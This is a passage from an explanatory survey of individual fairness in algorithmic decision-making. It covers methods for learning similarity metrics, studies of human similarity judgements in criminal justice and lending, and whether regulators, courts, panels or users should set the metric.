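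This guarantee holds only if the overseer catches every breach and judges similarity exactly according to a Mahalanobis metric. It also covers only people who apply in the same round, so a lender could accept someone on Monday and refuse an identical applicant on Tuesday without any breach. Gillen and colleagues chose this limit because the algorithm would otherwise always have to stay consistent with decisions it made before it knew anything about the metric.

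*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) removes most of these assumptions. The auditor only has to name one unfairly treated pair per round, if there is one. The distances behind the auditor's judgements must be non-negative and the same in both directions, but they need not follow a formula or obey the triangle inequality, and they may change from round to round. Bechavod and colleagues convert the problem into ordinary classification without a fairness constraint, so that existing learning algorithms can solve it.

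Under these weaker assumptions, the number of rounds with a breach can now grow roughly with the square root of the total number of rounds, so it can keep rising as long as the algorithm runs. Bechavod and colleagues also guarantee that, if applicants arrive at random, the average of the algorithm's classifiers is approximately fair to most pairs of applicants. Ignoring constant factors, this guarantee exempts about 10% of pairs after 10,000 rounds and 1% after 100 million. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) presents algorithms with better bounds for the same kind of problem.

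With flagging, the designer has less control over the comparisons, because the pairs come from whoever applies. The designer still chooses the features and the auditor, and usually how large a breach the auditor may overlook. The auditor can object only after the system has treated someone unfairly. Bechavod and colleagues' method also produces no metric, so critics have no formula to inspect.

### Learning from noisy comparisons

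Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask only Ilvento's triplet question. In their medical example, an expert looks at three chest X-rays and says whether the first is more like the second or the third in its evidence for pneumonia. The method needs no numerical answers, allows for mistakes in the expert's answers, and produces an explicit Mahalanobis metric.

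Olson and colleagues describe the mistakes with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. In this version, the probability that an arbiter says person *i* is more like *k* than *j* is

exp(*d*²(*i*, *j*)) / (exp(*d*²(*i*, *j*)) + exp(*d*²(*i*, *k*))).

If *j* and *k* are equally far from *i*, the arbiter is equally likely to choose either. If *j*'s squared distance is larger by 1, the arbiter chooses *k* 73% of the time, and if it is larger by 3, 95% of the time. Arbiters therefore make most of their mistakes when the two distances are similar, which seems realistic.

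The method also assumes that the metric depends on only a few combinations of features. Ilvento had already given a reason to expect this. An arbiter cannot keep a whole college application in mind at once, so she probably compares applicants on a few broad qualities, such as talent and work ethic, even if she could not explain how she judges them from the file.

The algorithm looks for the weights that make the arbiters' answers most probable. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the fit. This might converge slowly, or not at all, from a poor starting point, so the algorithm first makes a rough estimate. For each person *i*, it simulates a random walk among the other people that tends to move towards people the arbiters judged further from *i*. The walk spends more time on people who are further away, and the logarithm of the time spent on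 each person gives their squared distance from *i*, up to a constant. The algorithm removes the constants and solves for the weights that match these distances. Olson and colleagues proved that gradient descent works well when it starts from this estimate.

### How answers change the weights

A simplified example has two features, test scores and grade averages, and no weight for the combination. The weights are *w*ₛ for each 100 points on the test and *w*g for each half point of grade average. Three applicants have the same file as Ana with one exception each:

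- Ben's test score is 100 points lower, so his squared distance from Ana is *w*ₛ.
- Carla's grade average is half a point lower, so hers is *w*g.
- Ella's grade average is a full point lower, so hers is 4*w*g.

Suppose the algorithm starts with both weights at 1. The model then predicts that arbiters will split evenly on whether Ana is more like Ben or Carla, but 73% of them choose Carla. The test score evidently matters more to them than equal weights imply. Gradient descent raises *w*ₛ and lowers *w*g in proportion to the error, which is 0.23. If it changes each weight by 0.23, the weights become 1.23 and 0.77, and the predicted share rises to 61%. Further steps bring the prediction to 73%, at which point *w*ₛ exceeds *w*g by 1.

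This question determines only the difference between the weights, so 3 and 2 would fit as well as 2 and 1. A second question, whether Ana is more like Ben or Ella, can determine the weights themselves. If 88% choose Ben, 4*w*g must exceed *w*ₛ by about 2. Combined with the difference from the first question, this makes *w*ₛ about 2 and *w*g about 1.

| Choose Carla over Ben | Choose Ben over Ella | Weight on test scores | Weight on grades |
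|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 88% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 88% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 88% | 98% | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the arbiters give test scores twice the weight of grades, as in the first row, but they agree with one another more often. Both weights double, which makes every distance about 41% larger. Under the Lipschitz condition, the university could then increase every difference in treatment by the same proportion, only because the arbiters agreed more. If they never disagreed, no finite weights would fit best, because larger weights would always fit better.

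A university cannot work out from triplet answers how much difference in treatment a given distance should allow. Ilvento at least asks arbiters about this directly, through numerical questions. In Olson and colleagues' method, the designer must still choose the scale, and a dishonest organisation could exploit that choice.

### Guarantees and tests

Olson and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated weights is at most a constant times (*e*^(−*T*) + 1/*n*), where *T* is the number of gradient descent steps and *n* is the number of people sampled. After enough steps, doubling the number of people roughly halves the bound. They assume that people's features come from a single distribution without too many extreme values, and that the distances between people are not all nearly the same. They also assume that arbiters answer a fixed share of all possible triplet questions, so doubling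 the number of people multiplies the number of questions by about eight.

This would be a heavy burden in practice. The tests on artificial data used 120 people with 20 features each and included half of all possible triplets, or more than 800,000 answers. An arbiter who took ten seconds over each would need about 2,300 hours. Olson and colleagues call triplet questions reasonable to use in the real world. Each question may well be reasonable on its own, but the researchers would have to show that the method works with far fewer of them.

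Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm without arbiters. For each dataset, they generated a "true" metric at random and simulated answers from it with the Bradley-Terry model. Some datasets were artificial, and others were real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. The estimated weights quickly approached the true ones in every test. This is good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that people answer as the model predicts.

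They then trained a neural network to be fair under the estimated metric and checked whether it was also fair under the true one. Their main measure is a ratio comparing the network's error for each person with its error for a similar person, whom an algorithm picks because the network does badly on them. A ratio close to 1 means similar people fare about equally well. In the five main tests, the average ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01 under both metrics, and the two results never differed by more than 1%. In another test, on crime data, the two results differed by about 6%.

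The results are much less reassuring under the original definition, which uses the largest ratio of the difference in two people's treatment to the distance between them. In one test on artificial data, this ratio was 13.6 under the estimated metric and 26.1 under the true one. In the credit card test, it was 2.5 under the estimated metric and 0.9 under the true one. Olson and colleagues explain that the ratio is unstable because a tiny error in a very small distance can change it greatly. That is a good reason to report an average too, but the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair. In the first of these tests, an auditor with only the estimated metric would have thought the worst breach was about half as bad as it was.

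### Spreading a few judgements across a network

If arbiters can judge only a small share of pairs, a program might estimate the similarity of the rest. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) does this for graphs, meaning data about people or items and the connections between them, as in a social network or a recommendation service. It starts with similarity scores for only some pairs, which can come from experts or from a formula.

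The method alternates between two phases. The first trains a model on the main task, such as sorting users into categories, with a penalty whenever it represents two people very differently who are known to be highly similar. In the second, another model uses these representations to predict which other pairs are similar, and the method adds the most probable pairs to the list of known similar pairs. The first phase then repeats with the longer list.

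The guessing is difficult because a missing score does not mean that two people are dissimilar, so Salganik and colleagues treat such pairs as unknown. When very few scores are available, the second model tends to suggest only people who already appear in a scored pair, so the method also adds some random links to reach the rest of the network. In tests on six real graphs, the method improved individual fairness and kept the main task's accuracy high.

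Most of the links that shape the final model may be guesses. If the method adds 1,000 links in a round and picks 20% at random, 200 pairs of people count as similar without any evidence that they are. Treating two people alike by mistake is often less harmful than treating them differently by mistake, but it could deny extra help to someone who needs it. An early error may also spread, because the model bases its guesses on representations shaped by earlier links. The designer sets the number of links to add, the random share and the number of rounds, so an organisation that used the method should probably have arbiters check a sample of the guessed links.

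### What "the true metric" means

When researchers say that an algorithm recovers the true metric, they mean the metric that generated the arbiters' answers. Such a metric existed in Olson and colleagues' tests because they had created it. With real arbiters, the claim assumes that all of them share one metric, that it has the form the algorithm expects, that it depends only on features in the data, and that the arbiters' mistakes are random.

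The first assumption fails if the arbiters disagree systematically. Suppose half of them care only about test scores and the other half only about grades. If they are asked whether Ana is more like Ben or Carla, the first half will mostly choose Carla and the second half Ben. Fitting the model to this even split gives both features equal weight, a view that none of the arbiters holds. For small disagreements about numbers, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. If the disagreement is serious, the arbiters should discuss the case.

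The chosen features can also leave out information that the arbiters know. Ilvento imagines an applicant who took a year away from school. An arbiter would want to know whether the reason was illness or a suspension. If she finds out, but the data record only the missing year, no set of weights can reproduce her judgement. Some features, such as race, are controversial in themselves, and *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to use crowdworkers' judgements to decide whether they belong in the metric.

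Random mistakes tend to cancel out as the number of answers grows, but a bias that the arbiters share does not. If they all hold a career break against job candidates, the algorithm will learn a metric that separates mothers from other candidates, and more answers will only make that metric more precise. A designer could hold back some answers and check whether the metric predicts them. This would expose a wrong formula or a missing feature, but not a shared bias, because a metric that had learned the bias would predict the arbiters' answers well. In Olson and colleagues' medical example, later diagnoses could show that the experts had been wrong about which X-rays were alike, but a university has no comparable test for whether two applicants deserve the same chance.

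## What studies of people's similarity judgements show

Learning a similarity metric from arbiters works well only if they largely agree and judge fairly. Researchers have asked people for similarity judgements in several studies, most of them about American criminal defendants. They found moderate agreement, but the studies cannot establish that the judgements are fair.

### Race, age and sex in judgements about defendants

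*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* describes an experiment on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers wanted to know whether a similarity metric for such tools should count race, age or sex. They took 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland court records. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one low-risk and the other high-risk. In one pair, both had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. Participants judged whether the difference in ratings was fair.

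The 234 participants all lived in the United States and had a bachelor's degree. Each saw all 14 pairs in one of four versions. The control version gave only the class and type of the current charge and the numbers of previous arrests and convictions. The other three added race, age group or sex.

The researchers used the answers to calculate a metric's "badness" score. If a metric correctly puts two people close together, giving them opposite ratings should look unfair, so each answer of "fair" adds one point to the score. If "fair" answers became significantly more common when participants could see race, that would be a reason to leave race out of the metric.

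| Version | Participants | Answers of "fair" |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 61 | 54.0% |
| With race | 57 | 55.9% |
| With age group | 60 | 58.5% |
| With sex | 56 | 54.2% |

None of the differences between versions was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the added features make no difference. If one treats every answer as independent, the data are compatible with age raising the share of "fair" answers by about zero to nine percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant gave 14 answers.

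More surprisingly, people in the control group, who saw only criminal histories, called the opposite ratings fair more than half the time, so most of their answers counted against even the basic metric. They may have thought the defendants less similar than the researchers did, or they may have accepted that a risk tool has to set a cutoff somewhere. The badness score does not distinguish between these explanations.

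The score could also be interpreted the opposite way. A participant who learns that one defendant is 20 and the other 45, and then calls their ratings fair, may think that age is a relevant difference, which would be a reason to include it in the metric. The researchers showed the same pairs in every version, and in ten of the 14 the defendants differed in race, sex and age group. A metric that included age might have put those defendants far apart, and then an answer of "fair" would not have been evidence against it.

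Participants could also explain their answers. The researchers analysed 66 explanations that mentioned age, 21 that mentioned sex and 13 that mentioned race. Nobody used race to justify a difference in ratings, and 11 of the 13 who mentioned it dismissed it as irrelevant. Participants used age to justify the difference in 41 of the 66 explanations, often saying that a younger person is less mature or has more years left in which to offend. The researchers suspected that some people were following a social norm against considering race. When asked which features a risk tool should use, 35.5% of participants accepted age, 17.5% sex and 6% race.

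The researchers conclude that the metric should count age and sex but ignore race. The fairness ratings do not support this distinction, because adding race had no more detectable effect than adding age or sex. The conclusion rests mainly on the researchers' legal and moral arguments. US courts scrutinise racial classifications more strictly than those based on age or sex. The researchers also argue that young people and men are more often violent, so age and sex help identify people who pose similar risks. They accept that race correlates with some features linked to violence, but they attribute this correlation to historical discrimination and argue that the metric should not use it.

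Their best argument is a hypothetical case in which two defendants differ only in race, and the tool rates the Black defendant high-risk and the white defendant low-risk. A metric that counts race might put the two far enough apart to excuse the different ratings. The argument is persuasive, but it is the kind of moral judgement that Fleisher said a metric requires in advance. A critic could ask why the origin of a correlation matters for race but not for sex, and the participants' answers would not help to settle that question.

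### How far people agree

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asked ten annotators whether a risk tool should treat pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data similarly. They judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. At these values, two annotators would agree on about three-quarters of the pairs if "yes" and "no" answers were equally common.

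Shah then used the majority's answers to fit one Mahalanobis metric for each group of defendants. A pair on which the annotators split six to four therefore counted as much as a unanimous one.

A second study measured how large a gap in risk scores people would accept between defendants whom the metric counted as similar. It addressed scale, which triplet questions do not settle. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each judged 200 pairs. Shah estimated that the gap respondents would accept half the time had a median of about 0.04 in the Black panel and 0.06 in the white panel.

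People within each panel differed much more than this. On a stricter measure requiring 90% acceptance, the middle half of the white respondents had limits ranging fivefold, from 0.035 to 0.178. The difference between the two panels on that measure could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the Black respondents judged only Black defendants and the white respondents only white defendants.

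An agreed limit on score gaps may also achieve little. Shah took a model that exceeded the limits for 22% of similar pairs and moved all its scores towards 0.5 until every gap was a tenth of its original size. None of these pairs then exceeded the limits, but every defendant was still on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, so a court that used this cut-off would have made the same decisions.

An earlier study, *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), inferred similarity from other judgements. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited 29 people who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed checks for speed and attention. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend, on a five-point scale, and decided whether to grant them bail. Participants disagreed widely about whether a given level of risk justified bail. One granted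 bail to 96% of the defendants they rated "likely" to reoffend, and another granted it to none.

Wang and colleagues used three methods to fit Mahalanobis metrics to the risk ratings. The learned metrics predicted the ratings of other defendants only slightly better than ordinary Euclidean distance did, but they were clearly better at predicting which of two defendants was closer to a third. Since the results are averages, they do not establish that one metric would suit all 20 jurors. The researchers also fitted a metric to the COMPAS tool's own scores, and it still got 29% to 39% of these three-way comparisons wrong, compared with 31% to 40% for Euclidean distance.

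These metrics probably reflect participants' predictions more than their views on fairness. Participants earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did, and lost ten cents for each that did not. Two defendants therefore counted as similar if participants thought them equally likely to reoffend, whether or not participants thought they deserved the same treatment.

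The 43 undergraduates in the trial by Jung and colleagues had more freedom because they received no guidance about fairness. A student who believed that the police targeted minorities could therefore discount a Black defendant's record. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to follow each student's answers. For some students, the algorithm could remove much of the unfairness with little loss of accuracy, but for others it could do no better than mix its most accurate model with random guesses.

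The number of pairs a student wanted treated alike explained only part of this variation. Among students who chose about 16 pairs, the classifiers' error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points. When Jung and colleagues pooled all 1,432 of the students' constraints, roughly a quarter of them accounted for all the lost accuracy. The trial could not measure how often the students agreed, because the researchers drew the pairs at random from about 17 million possibilities and two students would hardly ever have judged the same one. The researchers also did not test whether a single metric fitted the answers, because their method does not need one.

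### When the question or the judge changes

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 people to rate three ways of dividing $50,000 between two loan applicants. The lender could give everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. If the rates are 55% and 50%, a proportional split gives the applicants $26,190 and $23,810.

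On average, participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one at all four pairs of rates. They rated the equal split fairer than giving everything to the better applicant only when the rates were 55% and 50%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that people see applicants as similar enough for similar treatment only when the gap is about five percentage points. But the next gap they tested was 30 points, so the limit could be anywhere between 5 and 30.

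They also interpret the preference for proportional shares as support for calibrated fairness over individual fairness. This goes too far, because individual fairness does not require equal shares for people who differ. As they acknowledge, it allows the proportional split under a suitable metric.

In a second study, 1,800 other people also saw the applicants' races. When the repayment rates were 90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%, participants rated giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate fairer than an equal split only if that applicant was Black. When the rates were 70% and 40%, they rated the equal split fairer only if the applicant with the higher rate was white. Participants therefore seemed to think the same gap in repayment rates justified a larger difference in treatment when the Black applicant had the higher rate. No metric that ignores race can represent this pattern.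 Average ratings do not show how many people held each view, so the pattern may come from a minority with strong opinions.

Similarity judgements also depend on who makes them. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people whether it would be unfair to delete one online comment in a pair but not the other. The comments were often toxic, and those in each pair were alike except for the social group they mentioned. The pairs came from *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which used a majority vote where annotators disagreed. Disagreement there was usually slight, with nine annotators splitting eight to one on the median pair.

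Lerner and colleagues chose the 1,500 most disputed pairs, and people's answers on these differed significantly with their age, political stance and education. The odds that someone with only a high school education would accept unequal treatment were 0.79 times those of someone with a degree. Participants judged comments rather than people, but the differences are still a reason for caution about the Maryland experiment, whose participants all had degrees.

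Another experiment by several of the same researchers raises a different problem, that the data may omit what arbiters care about. Suppose two defendants each have eight arrests over four years. One has five in the first year, then two, one and none, while the other has the same numbers in reverse. A metric based on the total, like the count of prior offences in Shah's study, treats their records as identical.

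Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, asked 149 people to compare defendants' arrests or households' incomes over four years. Participants rated how different two people were in trend, in total and overall. For arrests, the overall ratings correlated at 0.71 with differences in trend and 0.50 with differences in total. For income, the figures were 0.79 and 0.65. Trends also mattered more when participants chose risk scores they thought fair.

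The design may have exaggerated the importance of trends, because participants saw little else and had to rate the trend before giving an overall judgement. Even so, a few noticed that information was missing. One explained a fall in income as "Possible retirement or loss of job", though the chart didn't show the cause.

### Language models as arbiters

Some developers may want to save money by asking a language model instead of people. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested a related ability. They gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered about whether one's own share of pirates' treasure was acceptable or should be swapped for someone else's.

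The models matched individual people's answers only 55% to 67% of the time. Part of the shortfall arose because people disagreed with each other, but the models also applied stricter standards than people did. More capable models were not reliably closer to human judgement. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the test, matched 61% of answers, while the much smaller Phi-4 matched 67%. Two models that Han and colleagues trained on the human answers mostly learned to repeat the most common response.

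Dividing treasure is a different task from judging which applicants are alike, so this is only indirect evidence against using models as arbiters. But a university would gain little by asking one model the same question a hundred times, because any bias from its training would affect all the answers.

### Biases that arbiters share

Fleisher argues that human arbiters have the same weakness. A large panel corrects random mistakes but not shared ones, and psychologists have found systematic biases in human judgement, including biases about race and gender that people may not know they have. Some critics think people are aware of these biases but refuse to admit them. Fleisher replies that secret biases would damage a metric just as much.

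Suppose arbiters compare a mother who took a career break with another job candidate, and the true distance between the two is 0.10. All the arbiters hold the break against her, which adds 0.15 to the distance each one reports. Each also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.20. Their answers will average about 0.25, but a single arbiter could easily answer 0.05 or 0.45.

Averaging the answers of *n* arbiters divides the random error by the square root of *n*. With 100 arbiters, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and the panel's average will usually be between 0.21 and 0.29. With 10,000, it falls to 0.002, but the average still centres on 0.25 because averaging does not reduce the bias the arbiters share. The Lipschitz condition then lets the employer give the mother a chance of the job up to 25 percentage points below the other candidate's, when the true distance allows only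 10.

Measures of agreement, such as the kappa in Shah's study, cannot detect this error. Arbiters who share a prejudice agree with one another because of it, so the bias itself may produce a high kappa.

One reply is that arbiters could correct their judgements through reflective equilibrium, as moral philosophers do. If they believe that caring for a child should not count against anyone, they would have to explain why they put the mother so far from the other candidate, and then revise either the principle or the distance. People who doubt that there is a true distance could also define a biased judgement as one that arbiters would withdraw after reflection.

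Fleisher mentions this method, but still thinks shared bias is a reason not to rely on individual fairness alone. Arbiters whose principles contain the same prejudice as their judgements would find nothing to correct. The method also takes time, and the median participant in the Maryland experiment spent only 18.5 minutes on the whole study, including 14 judgements and any written explanations.

An organisation could also choose its arbiters more carefully. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (2018) tested algorithms that assign cases to judges. In experiments with the COMPAS data, the algorithms kept decisions fair even when half the judges were biased against one group, and they worked better when the pool of judges was diverse. If only half the arbiters added 0.15 to the mother's distance, the panel's average error would be 0.075, and removing those arbiters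 would eliminate it. Careful selection would not reduce the error if every arbiter added 0.15.

The organisation would also have to find out which arbiters were biased. It could show them pairs of files that differ only in a career break and exclude anyone who gave a distance above 0. This tests only for biases that someone has thought of, and it assumes that a career break should not count. Training arbiters raises a similar problem, because whoever tells them which differences to ignore is partly choosing the metric.

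It is simpler to hide a protected attribute from the arbiters, and Shah's profile cards left out race. The arbiters then can't react to race when they compare two people, though they may still react to proxies for it. Hiding race can also stop them from correcting for an injustice, such as heavier policing of one group. The students in Jung and colleagues' study were free to make such corrections.

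Fleisher recommends checking the results against group statistics, which might reveal the effect of the extra 0.15 even if every arbiter thought the distance reasonable. In Jung and colleagues' trial, classifiers that followed the students' answers more strictly tended to have a smaller gap between Black and white defendants in false positive rates, meaning how often they wrongly predicted that someone would reoffend. The link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups, so an organisation cannot assume that satisfying its arbiters will also satisfy a group criterion.

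Group statistics cannot show which distances are wrong, and they miss bias against groups that nobody thought to compare. Fleisher considers them less prone to implicit bias than a learned metric, but not immune. If the employer found that it hired fewer mothers, someone would still have to judge whether the difference was justified, and that person might share the arbiters' view of career breaks.

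## Who should set the metric, and how the choice can be checked

An organisation that learns its metric from arbiters still has to choose the arbiters, so someone must have the final say. That could be the organisation, a regulator, a civil rights group, the courts, a panel of the people affected, or each person separately. Any of them can be biased or mistaken, so it also matters whether others can find errors in the metric.

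### Keeping the bank away from the data

In their advertising example, Dwork and colleagues would have an outside body set a public metric, the bank supply only the loss function, and the tracking network, as a trusted data owner, sort people. They think this would also suit the bank, which could rely on the data owner's guarantee and design its marketing without worrying about regulators.

The bank can't undo the fairness of the sorting if it learns only each visitor's category. Suppose the network gives Ana a 60% chance of being placed in a premium category and Ben a 50% chance, makes the random draw, and tells the bank the results. The bank then shows its best card to 90% of premium visitors and 10% of the rest. Ana's overall chance of seeing that card is 58% and Ben's is 50%, so the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to eight. Dwork and colleagues point out that no rule based only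 on the category can widen the gap beyond the metric's limit.

This protection fails if the bank recognises its visitors. If Ben already has an account there, the bank can use his history to show him a worse card than it shows other premium visitors. The network also earns its money from advertisers, so customers may wonder why they should trust it more than they trust the bank.

In advertising, a third party already holds the data. Universities and employers receive applications directly, so someone would have to create a data owner for them. The full arrangement, in which a data owner enforces a metric set by an outside party, seems to have been proposed but never used.

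### Decision-makers, regulators and civil rights groups

The decision-maker usually knows the task best. An admissions tutor has seen which differences between applications matter once students arrive, and Binns observes that the literature generally expects people like her to define the metric. Letting the decision-maker set the metric is also closest to current practice, since some admissions offices already add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. The main objection is that the organisation benefits from declaring people different.

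A regulator does not share that incentive, and it could impose one metric on all lenders so no lender could profit by adopting a laxer one than its rivals. Legislators have already settled small parts of such a metric. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender's scoring system may use age but may not count old age against an applicant, though the Act does not define how similar any two borrowers are.

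The usual worry about regulators is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Regulators often depend on companies for technical knowledge and may adopt their view of which differences matter. Capture would be hard to notice in a metric. If lenders persuaded the regulator to raise the weight on postcodes from 0.1 to 0.2, this could double the gap between otherwise identical applicants from different neighbourhoods while looking like a technical adjustment. Continual revision, which Dwork and colleagues favour, lets critics correct mistakes but also gives lobbyists repeated chances to influence the metric.

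Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose a metric, but a civil rights organisation only to propose one. Such an organisation knows how discrimination works and has no stake in the lender's profits. But nobody elected it, and it may overlook people outside the groups it was founded to protect.

American fair housing groups already decide which people count as alike when they choose the features that a pair of testers should share. They send a landlord two testers, one Black and one white, who present similar incomes and needs, and compare what the landlord tells them. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the complaint alleged that a company told a Black tester that it had no vacant apartments and told a white tester that it did. The US Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue, even though she had never intended to rent. Housing groups only judge which pairs are at distance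 0, so they never have to decide how much difference in treatment a difference in income would justify.

### How courts already compare people

Courts have been deciding who is comparable for much longer than computer scientists have. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the US Supreme Court said the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection is essentially a direction that "all persons similarly situated should be treated alike". The city had required a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities, but would not have required one for a nursing home or a fraternity house. The Court found no rational basis for the distinction. In effect, it ruled that the future residents were similar enough to nursing home residents and fraternity members for the purpose of this permit.

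According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), American doctrine on algorithmic discrimination centres on two theories. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group without adequate justification. The paper also describes a disagreement about the law's purpose. Supporters of anti-classification want decision-makers to stop sorting people by attributes such as race, while supporters of anti-subordination want the law to dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if this requires taking race into account.

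This disagreement is close to the one about the 100-point example. Supporters of anti-subordination favour an adjusted metric, while supporters of anti-classification object to it. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An American university could therefore hardly use a metric that adds points for race, even if a panel or regulator thought it fair. The ruling still allows a university to consider an applicant's own account of how race has affected her life, but reading such accounts one by one is closer to individualised justice than to applying a metric.

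Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, reviewed American law for standards that match the technical definitions of fairness. They traced individual fairness to the courts' language about "similarly situated" people, but found no state or federal statute or regulation that implements it, for instance by specifying how to measure the similarity of two defendants or how much their risk scores may differ.

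The review appeared in May 2025 and covers tools that predict reoffending, so a later law or one about lending could be an exception. Research published since then does not suggest that practice has changed much. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, from February 2026, describes individual fairness as underrepresented in real deployments compared with group fairness. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, from June 2026, reports that individual fairness is still often hard to use because a suitable metric is difficult to define. Neither paper surveys legislation, so the legal finding is secure only as of spring 2025.

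European law makes comparison more explicit. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that direct discrimination occurs when, because of a protected characteristic, someone is treated less favourably than another person (the comparator) "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". Unlike disparate treatment in American law, direct discrimination does not require intent to discriminate.

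The EU also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that rejected everyone shorter than 1.70 metres and so excluded a large majority of women. The Lipschitz condition permits treating unlike people alike, as the force did, so a system could satisfy individual fairness and still break European law.

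EU law has no complete list of who counts as comparable. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) notes that a successful case needs a legitimate comparator, but that the directives do not clearly define how to choose the group a claimant is compared with. For example, it is an open question whether an education from outside the EU is comparable with one from a member state, and anyone who builds a hiring metric has to choose a number for how similar the two are.

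Courts sometimes decide which people count as alike for a whole industry. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics showed different risks. The Court reasoned that the EU's own directive treated men and women as being in comparable situations with regard to premiums. The ruling in effect requires that sex add nothing to the distance between two customers, even though it helps predict what they will cost the insurer.

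Courts hear both sides, publish their reasons and are more independent than most regulators. But they act only after someone has suffered harm and brought a case, and they usually decide whether two people are comparable without saying how much the two differ. They are also limited to the grounds the law protects. Weerts and colleagues point out that the EU's directives do not cover disadvantage based on income, and that the Court has not explicitly recognised discrimination at the intersection of two characteristics. Their case-by-case rulings can set some of a metric's distances, but leave most of them open.

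### Panels and the user menu

People who live with a system's decisions may notice relevant differences that officials miss, and they have a claim to be heard. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), researchers asked people with a stake in automated hiring what they meant by fairness. Their answers overwhelmingly matched individual fairness. However, many participants seemed to see no other fairness problem as long as candidates were qualified, and the study does not settle what should make job seekers count as similar. A panel might therefore agree quickly on the principle of individual fairness but take much longer to agree on a metric.

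The main objection to panels is that their members may share a bias or disagree. A majority vote would settle disagreements, but it gives no extra weight to the members who know most about the question. Suppose ten people judge whether an employer may hold a career break against a candidate, and only two of them are mothers. If both mothers and two other members object, they lose by six votes to four. *Monotone Individual Fairness* describes earlier work by Bechavod and Roth on schemes that combine reports from several auditors by majority vote. Researchers have collected judgements from students and crowdworkers, but the majority schemes are mainly theoretical.

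Dwork and colleagues also suggest letting users of online advertising networks choose from a menu of metrics, each meant to protect certain attributes. A setting that only tells the network to ignore an attribute would protect users less. If a user asks the network to ignore her pregnancy, it can still infer it from her purchases. A metric that protects pregnancy would place her close to otherwise similar users who are not pregnant, which would limit how differently the network could treat her even if it inferred that she was pregnant. Dwork and colleagues had not developed the idea, and they asked whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people.

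Eva considers a version in which several equally accurate models yield different metrics and each person picks the one she likes best. He objects that people may be indifferent between the metrics or unable to choose, which would leave the choice of metric unsettled. They may also choose badly. He imagines a member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations and picks a metric insensitive to racial bias. The system may treat her fairly by that metric and unfairly by others, and Eva thinks it strange to call the system fair just because of her choice. His objection to letting an algorithm produce the metric also applies equally if algorithms produce the metrics people choose from.

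Eva's optimist is a convincing case against using the menu for loans or prison sentences, where the system may wrong her whether or not she notices. It is less convincing for advertisements, because whether an advertisement suits a person depends largely on what she wants to see. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) shows that a single metric can even harm the people it is meant to protect when their preferences differ. For example, two job seekers may have nearly identical qualifications, but one wants to teach and the other wants to work in a hospital. Individual fairness requires the network to show them nearly the same mix of advertisements, which neither wants.

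Kim and colleagues solve this without a menu. Their version lets a person's treatment differ from a similar person's by more than the metric allows, provided she likes it at least as much as some treatment the metric would have allowed. People then have a say over what they receive, while the metric stays the same for everyone.

Letting people choose from a menu of metrics creates another problem when they compete for something scarce. Suppose Ana chooses a metric that puts her 0.05 from Ben, and Ben chooses one that puts them 0.30 apart. If the university must satisfy both, Ana's stricter choice overrides Ben's. Every applicant would therefore do best to pick the metric that places them nearest to the strongest applicants.

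### Publishing the metric and the reasons for it

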